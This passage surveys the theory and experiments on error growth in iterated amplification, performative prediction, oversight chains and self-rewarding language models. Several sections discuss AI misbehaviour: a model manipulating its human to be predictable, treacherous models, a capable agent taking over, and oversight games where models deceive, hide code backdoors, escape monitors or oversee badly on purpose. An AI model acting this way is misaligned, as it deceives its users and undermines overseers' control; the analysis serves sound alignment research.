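However, a small $L$ dampens useful information along with errors. With $L = 0.9$, replacing every answer 50 layers down changes the probabilities at the top by at most 0.005. If the answer to a hard question depends on a proof found 50 layers down, $L$ can't be that small. Well-founded queries still make the fixed point unique in this case, but they don't stop errors from growing.

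### Stable is not the same as optimal

The same kind of loop arises in performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced to machine learning theory. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model's predictions change the data, people retrain it on the new data, and the new model changes the data again.

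Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell$ the loss. Retraining is the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, its expected loss on that data. In iterated amplification, the data are the answers Hugh gives when he consults the model, retraining is distillation, and HCH is a stable point.

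Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $s\beta/c$. Here $s$ is how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and $c$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If $s\beta/c$ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point. This factor corresponds to $L$, and to $\lambda$ in Lee and colleagues' analysis of robots. If each round uses only a finite sample, but the sample is large enough and $s\beta/c$ is below 1/2, the models still reach a small region around the stable point and stay there.

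According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining has no convergence guarantee if any one of the conditions fails. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however weakly the predictions affect the data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin comes up heads with probability $0.7 + 0.25\,(f - 0.5)$, where $f$ is the forecast. If the first forecast is 0.70, the true probability is 0.75, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.75, then to 0.7625, and eventually toward 0.767. This limit is stable and accurate, and its expected squared error is 0.179. The optimal forecast is 0.90. It is inaccurate, since the coin then comes up heads only 80% of the time, but it lowers the expected squared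 error to 0.170 by making the coin more predictable.

Here the stable model is honest, while the model with the lowest loss lowers its loss by exaggerating. Hubinger worried about the same effect, in which a model makes its human easier to predict. In amplification, the machine that always answers X achieves the lowest possible loss because Hugh's reply is completely predictable. A low imitation loss is therefore poor evidence that a fixed point is good.

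Even when the loss measures what matters, a stable point can be very bad. Perdomo and colleagues prove that any stable point and any optimal point are at most $2sG/c$ apart, where $G$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, so the two are close if predictions have little effect on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the only stable point can be the worst point, even when retraining converges to it.

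In a simple case of their example, $\theta$ is a number between −10 and 10, the data are always $z = 0.8\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. The best response to data $z$ is $\theta = z$, so each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8.

| Retrainings | $\theta$ | Loss on the data used for training | Loss on the data it then produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | −30.0 |
| 1 | 8 | −32.0 | −19.2 |
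| 2 | 6.4 | −20.5 | −12.3 |
| 3 | 5.12 | −13.1 | −7.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every retraining appears to improve the model. For instance, the first retraining lowers the loss from −30 to −32 on the data from the first model, but once the data change in response to the new model, its loss is −19.2. The process converges smoothly to $\theta = 0$, which has the highest loss of any model. The convergence condition holds, since $s\beta/c = 0.8$. The distance bound is 16, but every model is within 10 of 0, so the bound excludes none of them.

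Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data change in response to the model, then choosing the model that will do best on the changed data. That makes sense for a bank, but an assistant that people consult would then choose answers for their effect on the reader, which Hubinger wants to prevent with myopia. If the assistant's measured loss is based on how well it predicts that reader, the recommendation could lead directly to X.

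If retraining doesn't converge, a learner can get a weaker kind of stability by randomising over its past models. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* without any assumption about how the data respond. If an online learner has static regret $R$ after $T$ rounds, the mixture that picks one of its $T$ models at random is stable up to $R/T$, meaning no single model would do better by more than $R/T$ on the data the mixture produces. A single stable model may not exist, and when one does, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, as with some fixed points in Φ-regret.

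In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1, with a squared error of 1 every time. A learner that forecasts the average of all past outcomes, as in the guessing game, soon stays close to 1/2. Orabona's bound on its static regret holds even though the outcomes react to its forecasts, so after 1,000 rounds the randomised mixture of its forecasts is stable to within 0.032. Its average error approaches 0.25, the best any forecast can achieve here.

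The theorem guarantees only stability, though. In Miller and colleagues' example, a learner that starts at $\theta = 0$ and stays there has zero regret, and its mixture is perfectly stable even though $\theta = 0$ is the worst possible point.

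## Whether errors stay small over many rounds, 2016–2026

A loop of amplification and distillation keeps its errors small only if each round removes about as much error as it adds. Simple amplification adds error because one bad subanswer can spoil the whole result. To offset this, Christiano proposed reliability amplification in October 2016, which combines several copies of an agent that usually works into a group that fails less often.

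### Voting among copies

Christiano considered a drastic kind of failure, in which each copy is aligned with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and works against its user with probability $\varepsilon$. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

Suppose two good copies always outvote a bad one, as in Hugh's majority vote. If the copies fail independently and distillation adds $\delta$ to the failure rate, one round gives

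$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = 3\varepsilon_t^2 - 2\varepsilon_t^3 + \delta.$$

If the failure rate starts at 5% and each distillation adds 2 percentage points, the first vote cuts the rate to 0.7% and distillation raises it to 2.7%. The rate is 2.2% after the second round and settles near 2.1%. If the copies always fail together, the vote doesn't lower the rate, which climbs by 2 points a round to 25% after ten rounds.

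Real copies probably fall in between. In the table, the three copies succeed or fail together in some share of cases and independently in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the copies succeed or fail as one | Failure rate after ten rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | Steady |
| 50% | 4.6% | Steady |
| 90% | 17.6% | Still rising |
| 100% | 25% | Still rising |

The change comes at about 79%. Above that share, the failure rate has no level below one half at which it could settle. Copies of one network may well be above it, because a network that always fails on the same 5% of questions also has an average failure rate of 5%, and a vote among its copies changes nothing. (Judges that share a blind spot have the same problem.)

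Even when failures are independent, voting lowers the failure rate only if the starting rate $\varepsilon$ is low. If a team makes ten decisions, any of which can spoil the result, and settles each one by a vote of three, its failure rate is about $30\varepsilon^2$. A starting rate of 1% falls to about 0.3%, but one of 5% rises to about 7%.

The good copies also have to recognise a bad proposal. The probability that one of the three copies is bad is about $3\varepsilon$. If the group picks a proposal at random when this happens, it fails a third of the time, so the overall failure rate is still about $\varepsilon$. Christiano gives an example where the failure rate can't fall below 1%. An agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't agree on any of them.

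Long tasks are even harder, because choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. The others can't take over if that copy later fails, so the group needs a plan that all of them can continue. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also steer them towards failures they can't foresee.

Voting takes time that the copies could have spent on the task, so it reduces capability somewhat. Suppose amplification adds 5 units of capability and makes failures ten times likelier, while each vote removes 1 unit and makes failures four times rarer. Two votes make failures sixteen times rarer, which more than offsets one amplification, and the agent still gains 3 units. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure could increase capability without making failures more likely.

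He expected an overseer who scores actions to need less of this protection than one who demonstrates them. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wrong score 1% of the time, an action's average score changes by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores badly.

Farlamp, a small project funded by Christiano, studied overseer failures using the code from the 2018 amplification experiment. With a tiny model and easy tasks, the student became more reliable than the overseer that taught it, possibly because random mistakes have no consistent pattern to learn. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a student would learn a systematic mistake as easily as a correct answer. Errors in the setup also made some of the project's other results useless. Its researcher left the field in 2020, when the planned reinforcement-learning version was still at the design stage.

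### A bound for one round

Another approach is to make each imitation step safe enough that it introduces little error. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) describes a learner that keeps many candidate models of its demonstrator and underestimates the probability of every action. If one leading candidate gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner uses the lower figure for each action, 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks the demonstrator what to do.

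If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the learner in charge is bounded. The learner also soon asks questions only rarely. The result holds even if the world never resets, so it covers irreversible mistakes. It assumes that one of the candidate models of the demonstrator is correct.

In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that iterated amplification is a series of imitation problems, so the model could move further from the human at every distillation even if the drift in each one is limited. One of the result's co-authors agreed, saying that the bounds should chain together but "would definitely grow".

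Another participant didn't consider this fatal, arguing that amplification only makes the imitation last longer, so the learner has to be more cautious, and that the downside of this caution is bounded. The participant saw a second difficulty in that, after enough rounds, the amplified system is too complex for the learner to simulate exactly, so none of the learner's candidate models is correct. The proposed remedy was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where every available model is wrong, but nobody in the exchange worked it out.

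Suppose each round guarantees that the student's probability of catastrophe is at most $1+\eta$ times its teacher's, and that amplification adds no risk of its own. After $n$ rounds, the probability can have grown by a factor of at most $(1+\eta)^n$. For $\eta = 0.1$, that factor is 2.6 after ten rounds and 117 after fifty. Setting $\eta = 1/n$ keeps it below 2.72 for any number of rounds. But one commenter argued that the number of questions to the human must grow at least as fast as $1/\eta$, so $n$ rounds would need at least on the order of $n^2$ questions. For HCH, the same commenter thought $\eta$ might have to be as small as one divided by the number of people in the tree.

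The number of questions also depends on how many candidates are treacherous, meaning they predict the human well until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm. For a human who always answers the same way, a method sketched in the discussion needs a number of questions roughly equal to the total prior probability of the treacherous candidates divided by that of the correct one, plus a logarithmic term. A ratio of 100 would be manageable, but one participant gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method useless.

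### What has to stay the same

These calculations all assume that failure means the same thing in every round. Stuart Armstrong questioned this assumption in *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, a response to Christiano's original scheme.

In Armstrong's example, a reward function $r$ matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. A human trains the first agent, a more powerful version of that agent sets the reward for the next, and so on. If the humans never look for stranger test cases, the best outcome is that the agents' rewards converge to $r$. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over. It has the same objective as the agent before it, but it can push the world into circumstances where $r$ no longer matches what people want.

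No round in this story adds error. The distance between each agent's goal and its predecessor's can be zero, so the error recursion for repeated amplification would give a total error of zero. The agents became misaligned anyway, because their capacity grew, and Armstrong concluded that "aligned" has no meaning separate from capacity.

Christiano answered that an aligned agent is one that tries its best to do what people want. If an agent gives its successor the reward $r$ when maximising $r$ clearly conflicts with human interests, it has already failed by that standard. He added that such an agent doesn't need a full account of human values. A person can try to help someone else, or even an alien, without knowing exactly what they want.

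Christiano conceded that a trained agent might try to help in familiar situations but behave catastrophically in new ones. Armstrong replied that this was probably his whole objection. Christiano saw it as a general problem of making machine learning robust, which could arise even with a correct reward function and could be studied separately. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that a scheme for building better reward functions would be needlessly complicated if the reward function weren't the problem.

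Another commenter pointed out that each agent in the scheme maximises only its next score. Its ability to plan comes from the overseer's judgment of long-term consequences, so where that judgment is poor, the agent should be incompetent rather than dangerous. This makes Armstrong's takeover less likely, but only if training produces an agent that maximises nothing beyond the next score.

Christiano's definition gives the word a meaning at any level of capacity, but it is hard to use in a calculation because nobody can yet measure what an agent is trying to do. A failure rate of 2% is informative only if someone can tell which decisions failed.

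### Chains of overseers

Oversight games avoid that problem because each one has a winner. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a fictional company.

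They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale and compared these ratings with its general Elo, which comes from people's votes between chatbots. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the two players' ratings in step $j$, the chain succeeds with probability

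$$P(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. The table applies the formula to a 1,000-point gap in general Elo, assuming that each point of general Elo adds one point to a model's rating in either role.

| Steps | Guard 800 points ahead at equal general ability | Neither ahead at equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.32% |
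| 2 | 72% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.21% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 77% | under 0.001% |

Small steps help a great deal when the game favours the overseer. When it doesn't, every extra step makes things worse.

Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, given a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps for each game. The Debate rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses wins half the time. The rates fall further when the target model is stronger.

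These are extrapolations, because the models played only single steps. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes one step is fully trustworthy in the next. A model that hid a flaw in step 2 might oversee step 3 badly on purpose. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, so they may be better or worse opponents than a model with deceptive aims of its own.

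In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a real chain of models, though to solve chess puzzles rather than to catch deception. The first teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of the puzzles. Each student then taught a larger one, up to a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Random sample of the teacher's labels | Same number of labels, chosen by a filter |
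|---|---|---|
| Taught directly by the smallest model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Taught through the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |

Training on the same number of official solutions gave 40.0%. The filter is a small network that takes the teacher's internal activations and estimates whether the teacher's answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. About 95% of the answers kept from the smallest teacher matched the official solution. The filter also tended to keep easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the largest model's gain, because in the direct version a random sample with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%. Training on official solutions to the puzzles the filter kept gave 43.6%, so most of the advantage over ordinary training on official solutions came from the choice of puzzles.

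Discarding doubtful labels therefore limited the spread of errors without a vote. But the filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the chain depended on outside information about what was correct. Each student was also larger than its teacher, so a loop that retrains one model of fixed size might gain less.

### A collapse without a faulty judge

The voting calculation assumes that training adds only a small amount of error per round, but Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found that it can add far more. Lin trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems. Its pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

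A grader ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 otherwise, so no model judged the answers. If the model had learned to exploit a faulty judge, its measured score should have stayed high while its true performance fell, but here the measured score collapsed. The run is therefore evidence of unstable optimisation and doesn't bear on judge error. Lin attributes the collapse to continued training narrowing the model's behaviour around brittle patterns and overwriting its general ability to write code.

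The 200-step run used a single random seed, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes. All these runs used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely. Penalties for moving away from a reference model, which resemble the small steps of conservative policy iteration, didn't help. After three linked runs of 50 steps, pass@1 was 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with one that increased from run to run. Lin suggests that the penalties tied each new run to the damaged model produced by the previous run.

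Restarting from a good checkpoint worked better. A new 20-step run from the step-50 model ended at 81%, while one from the step-150 model ended at 0%. In chains of ten 20-step runs, stopping each run near its expected peak and passing its best checkpoint to the next raised the final average from 11.8% to 22.2%. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, reached 20.7% without such a rule, but pass@1 still fell by about 17 points from its peak within each run.

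## Self-rewarding language models and what their theorems guarantee, 2024–2026

In Lin's coding runs, a program checked every answer, so the rewards came from outside the model. Most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. A self-rewarding language model instead scores its own answers and trains on the scores, in rounds of four steps each.

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
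2. The same model scores them. The score may be the probability the model gives an answer, how often its other answers agree, or a mark it gives when prompted to act as a judge.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The new model becomes both writer and judge for the next round.

Steps 1 and 2 are the amplification, and step 3 is the distillation. The current benchmark is therefore the old model plus a filter that the old model also supplies.

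Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use "self-improvement" more broadly, for any automated loop in which each round builds on the last without needing continued human labels. Their definition allows outside checkers. The theorems on self-rewarding models cover the stricter case, where the model has only its own judgment.

### Sharpening

It isn't obvious why self-rewarding should work, since the model receives no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract. It is easy to compute the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most likely answer can be very hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

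Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, can miss the likeliest answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5, while after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, but the likeliest answer starts with B and has probability 0.36. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the likeliest answer when that answer's probability is above 0.5.

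They call a process sharpening if it moves probability towards answers that the model itself scores highly. In their theorems, the score is the log-probability of the answer. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $y_0^*(x)$ its most likely answer to question $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is sharpened to accuracy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y_0^*(x)\mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

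For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this means that on at least 90% of questions, the trained model gives the starting model's top answer with probability at least 0.8. The benchmark is the fixed policy that always gives that answer.

The simplest method draws many answers to each question, keeps the likeliest one and trains on it. This fails if the favourite answer never turns up, so the theory depends on a coverage coefficient,

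$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples it takes to see the favourite answer once. If every token in that answer has probability 0.9, a 20-token answer takes about 8 samples and a 100-token answer about 38,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs on the order of $C\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\Pi$ is the class of models. The simple method matches this as long as $\delta$ isn't tiny. A method that explores deliberately can need far fewer samples when the models have a convenient structure, such as when an answer's probability depends in a simple way on $d$ features. The number of samples can then be polynomial in $d$ even when $C$ is exponential in $d$.

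None of this shows that the likeliest answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tested that separately, with seven models and six sets of questions, by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the likeliest. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task. GPT-3.5 got worse at school mathematics because its likeliest answers tended to be short and leave out the reasoning.

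They then trained two models on the models' own most likely answers. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose 19% above its greedy baseline on the harder MATH problems, but only 2% on the school problems in GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure directly how much a model's judgment is worth. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers, $g$ the model that judges them, and $f_g$ the distribution of $f$'s answers after $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation–verification gap is

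$$\text{gap}(f,g) = V(f_g) - V(f).$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 32 correct and 24 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are correct, 17 points above the model's original accuracy.

If training reproduces the filtered answers with a loss of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$, then

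$$V(A_t) - V(A_{t-1}) \;\ge\; \text{gap}(A_{t-1},A_{t-1}) - \varepsilon_{\text{update}}.$$

The gap is the true value that amplification adds in the round, so the model can't calculate it without the correct answers. The update error is the loss from distillation.

Song and colleagues used the correct answers to measure the gap for several families of models. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format, not from judgment, which is why the accuracy of two models rose by more than the gap in the first round.

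The gap also depends on the task. For trivia questions it was below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know who wrote a song can't check the answer either. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers raised this to 25.8%. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished Sudoku grid takes only simple rules.

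When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used a more capable writer, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. In a self-rewarding loop the judge improves too, so the outcome depends on whether it improves as fast as the writer.

### A theorem for many rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis of sharpening to repeated rounds. The reward in each round is the current model's own log-probability,

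$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

The next model maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_t$, so a small $\beta$ allows a large change. In practice the model draws $n$ pairs of its own answers, and training fits the difference in reward within each pair.

Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the favourite answer of the current model. The policy condition number is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

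This is the same coverage coefficient, computed for the current model. It equals 1 if the model's most likely answer always has probability one, 2 if that answer always has probability one half, and about 1,000 if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers.

The first theorem shows how badly a single round can go. Call the round a failure on a question if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. On some problems, every self-rewarding method has a failure rate of at least

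$$\Pr_x\Big[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x) \le \tfrac12\Big] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With $\kappa_0 = 50$, $\log|\Pi| = 20$ and 100,000 pairs, this comes to 10%. Getting it down to 1% would take ten million pairs.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ new pairs in each. With high probability,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{E_{\text{fixed}} + E_{\text{start}}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},$$

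where

$$E_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{1/c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{start}} = \sqrt{\kappa_0 \big/ \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{T-1}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability, over all questions and all models in the run, that a model assigns to its own most likely answer. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the model class to contain the exact solution.

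The starting model's condition number appears only in $E_{\text{start}}$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 50$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.5$, and ignoring the hidden factors, the bound is 8.5% after one round, 5.4% after two and 5.0% after three, where it stays. After that, only more data lowers the bound, and halving it takes four times as many pairs per round because it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

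The proof follows the condition number from round to round. The failure rate in one round depends on the square root of the previous condition number, and the next condition number depends on that failure rate, which gives a recursion of the form

$$\kappa_t \le M + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}.$$

The square root pulls large values down towards a fixed point. Fu and colleagues call this a contraction, but it is weaker than the kind that would give HCH a unique fixed point by bringing whole policies closer together. It acts only on the condition number, which measures confidence and is 1 for both of two models that are certain of opposite answers.

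The fading term also matters less than its exponent suggests. Because $c$ covers every round including the start, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$ and $E_{\text{start}}$ can never exceed $E_{\text{fixed}}$, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure about even one question, $c$ is small and $1/\sqrt c$ stays large however long training runs. The bound therefore still depends on the starting model, although Fu and colleagues describe the final error as independent of it.

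The definition of $c$ implies $\kappa_t \le 1/c$ in every round. Substituting this into the one-round bound gives the limiting term without any argument about repetition. The result depends mostly on the assumption that confidence never drops below $c$.

There is a simpler reason to expect the starting model's doubts to fade. If training finds the exact solution in every round, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

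For $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one answer probability 0.02 and each of 98 others 0.01. The probability of the most likely answer rises to 0.04, 0.14, 0.72 and 0.999 over four rounds, while the condition number falls from 50 to 1.001. As Fu and colleagues argue, a model that starts with its probability spread over many answers quickly concentrates it on one.

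### When the favourite answer is wrong

The same update reinforces a wrong answer just as strongly as a right one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one probability 0.55. The odds on the wrong answer are 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22, and each round squares them.

| Round | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
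| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.002 |

The condition number improves in every round, and regret against the current benchmark stays at zero because distillation is exact. Regret against the starting model is 1.33 over the five rounds, out of a possible 2.25. The change is much more abrupt under the theorem's conditions. With 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ has to be around 0.01, which raises the odds to the power 101, so one exact round leaves the model practically certain of the wrong answer.

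None of this contradicts Fu and colleagues' theorem, which bounds how often the final model fails to give high probability to its own most likely answer. Huang and colleagues at least compare the final model with the starting model's most likely answers. Fu and colleagues use the final model's own, so a model that had drifted to confident nonsense would satisfy their bound. To conclude anything about accuracy, we have to assume that a model's most likely answers are usually right.

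Sharpening can help a good deal if the model's most likely answers are usually right. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer with probability 0.55 on 70% of questions and 0.45 on the other 30%. Its average accuracy starts at 52% and approaches 70% within five rounds. It can't go higher, because the model has settled on the wrong answer to the remaining questions. Sharpening also makes repeated attempts less useful, which average accuracy doesn't show. At the start, 32 attempts at a question would almost certainly include a right answer, but after five rounds they would do so on only about 72% of questions.

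Song and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K. Over several rounds, the chance of at least one right answer in a few attempts rose, while the chance in many attempts fell.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result for models that reward agreement with the majority of their own answers. Training converges to a policy that always gives the initial majority answer, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority never changes, so they also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was an answer's log-probability divided by its length, which is close to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theorem. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

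However, another of their experiments doesn't fit the odds calculation. They trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, yet its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The calculation treats every question separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can improve or worsen its answers to others.

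In longer runs on thousands of problems, accuracy rose and then fell while agreement with the majority kept rising, which is one way a learner can exploit its judge. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces such a collapse to wrong labels. The share of correct majority labels had been falling before accuracy dropped. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, but this requires knowing which labels are wrong.

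*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists two conditions for rewarding confidence. The model must already give good answers a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. The theorems quantify the first condition, but the second is an empirical matter and can hold for one set of questions but not another.

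### Logic puzzles with known answers

One way to see how much the second condition reduces performance is to train the same model twice, once on its own judgments and once on correct labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The solver has to work out which islanders are lying from what they say about each other. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more islanders are harder.

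In the basic method, the model solves puzzles with two or three islanders and then judges each solution several times. If enough verdicts agree, the solution counts as accepted or rejected. Training makes accepted solutions more likely than rejected ones. Because the judge is the same model with a different prompt, not its log-probability, the experiment tests the general account of sharpening more than the exact theorem.

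Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders started at 31.0% and rose to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points shrink roughly exponentially, although the last is smaller than the spread between repeated tests. Each figure is the best result from four settings for how many verdicts must agree, and choosing the best setting requires knowing the correct answers. In the third round, the other settings gave between 40.4% and 42.6%.

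The best result with correct labels was 53.3%, but that run also trained on puzzles with four and five islanders. The table compares runs on the same puzzles.

| Puzzles used in training | Model's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 islanders | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 2–5 islanders, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| 2–3 islanders, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Correct labels raised scores by 6 to 9 points, and better scheduling didn't remove the difference. The order of the labels also mattered. A model that used its own labels in the first stage and correct ones in the second also reached 53.3%, while one that did the reverse reached at most 48.0%. The model's own labels were apparently good enough to prepare it for harder puzzles, but less effective than correct labels for training on those puzzles.

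The gap nearly disappeared for a larger model with a more elaborate method. When the judge rejected a solution, it gave feedback and the model tried again. Training used pairs in which the judge rejected the first attempt and accepted the revision. The last column below gives the share of the gain from correct labels that the model achieved without them.

| Model | Before training | Own labels, with revision | Correct labels | Share of the gain |
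|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

Results for the three Gemma models suggest that self-training works better in larger models, and Song and colleagues also found that very small models couldn't improve themselves. But Qwen2.5 7B did much worse than the smaller 4B Gemma model, so size isn't the whole explanation. The 12B result also comes from comparing a compute-intensive procedure of repeated feedback and revision with ordinary training on correct labels.

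The judge's mistakes help explain the gap. Qi and colleagues had the untrained 4B model judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. It accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect ones, only a little better than guessing. They also found that self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed the chance of finding a solution in 32 attempts, as we would expect if training mostly makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce.

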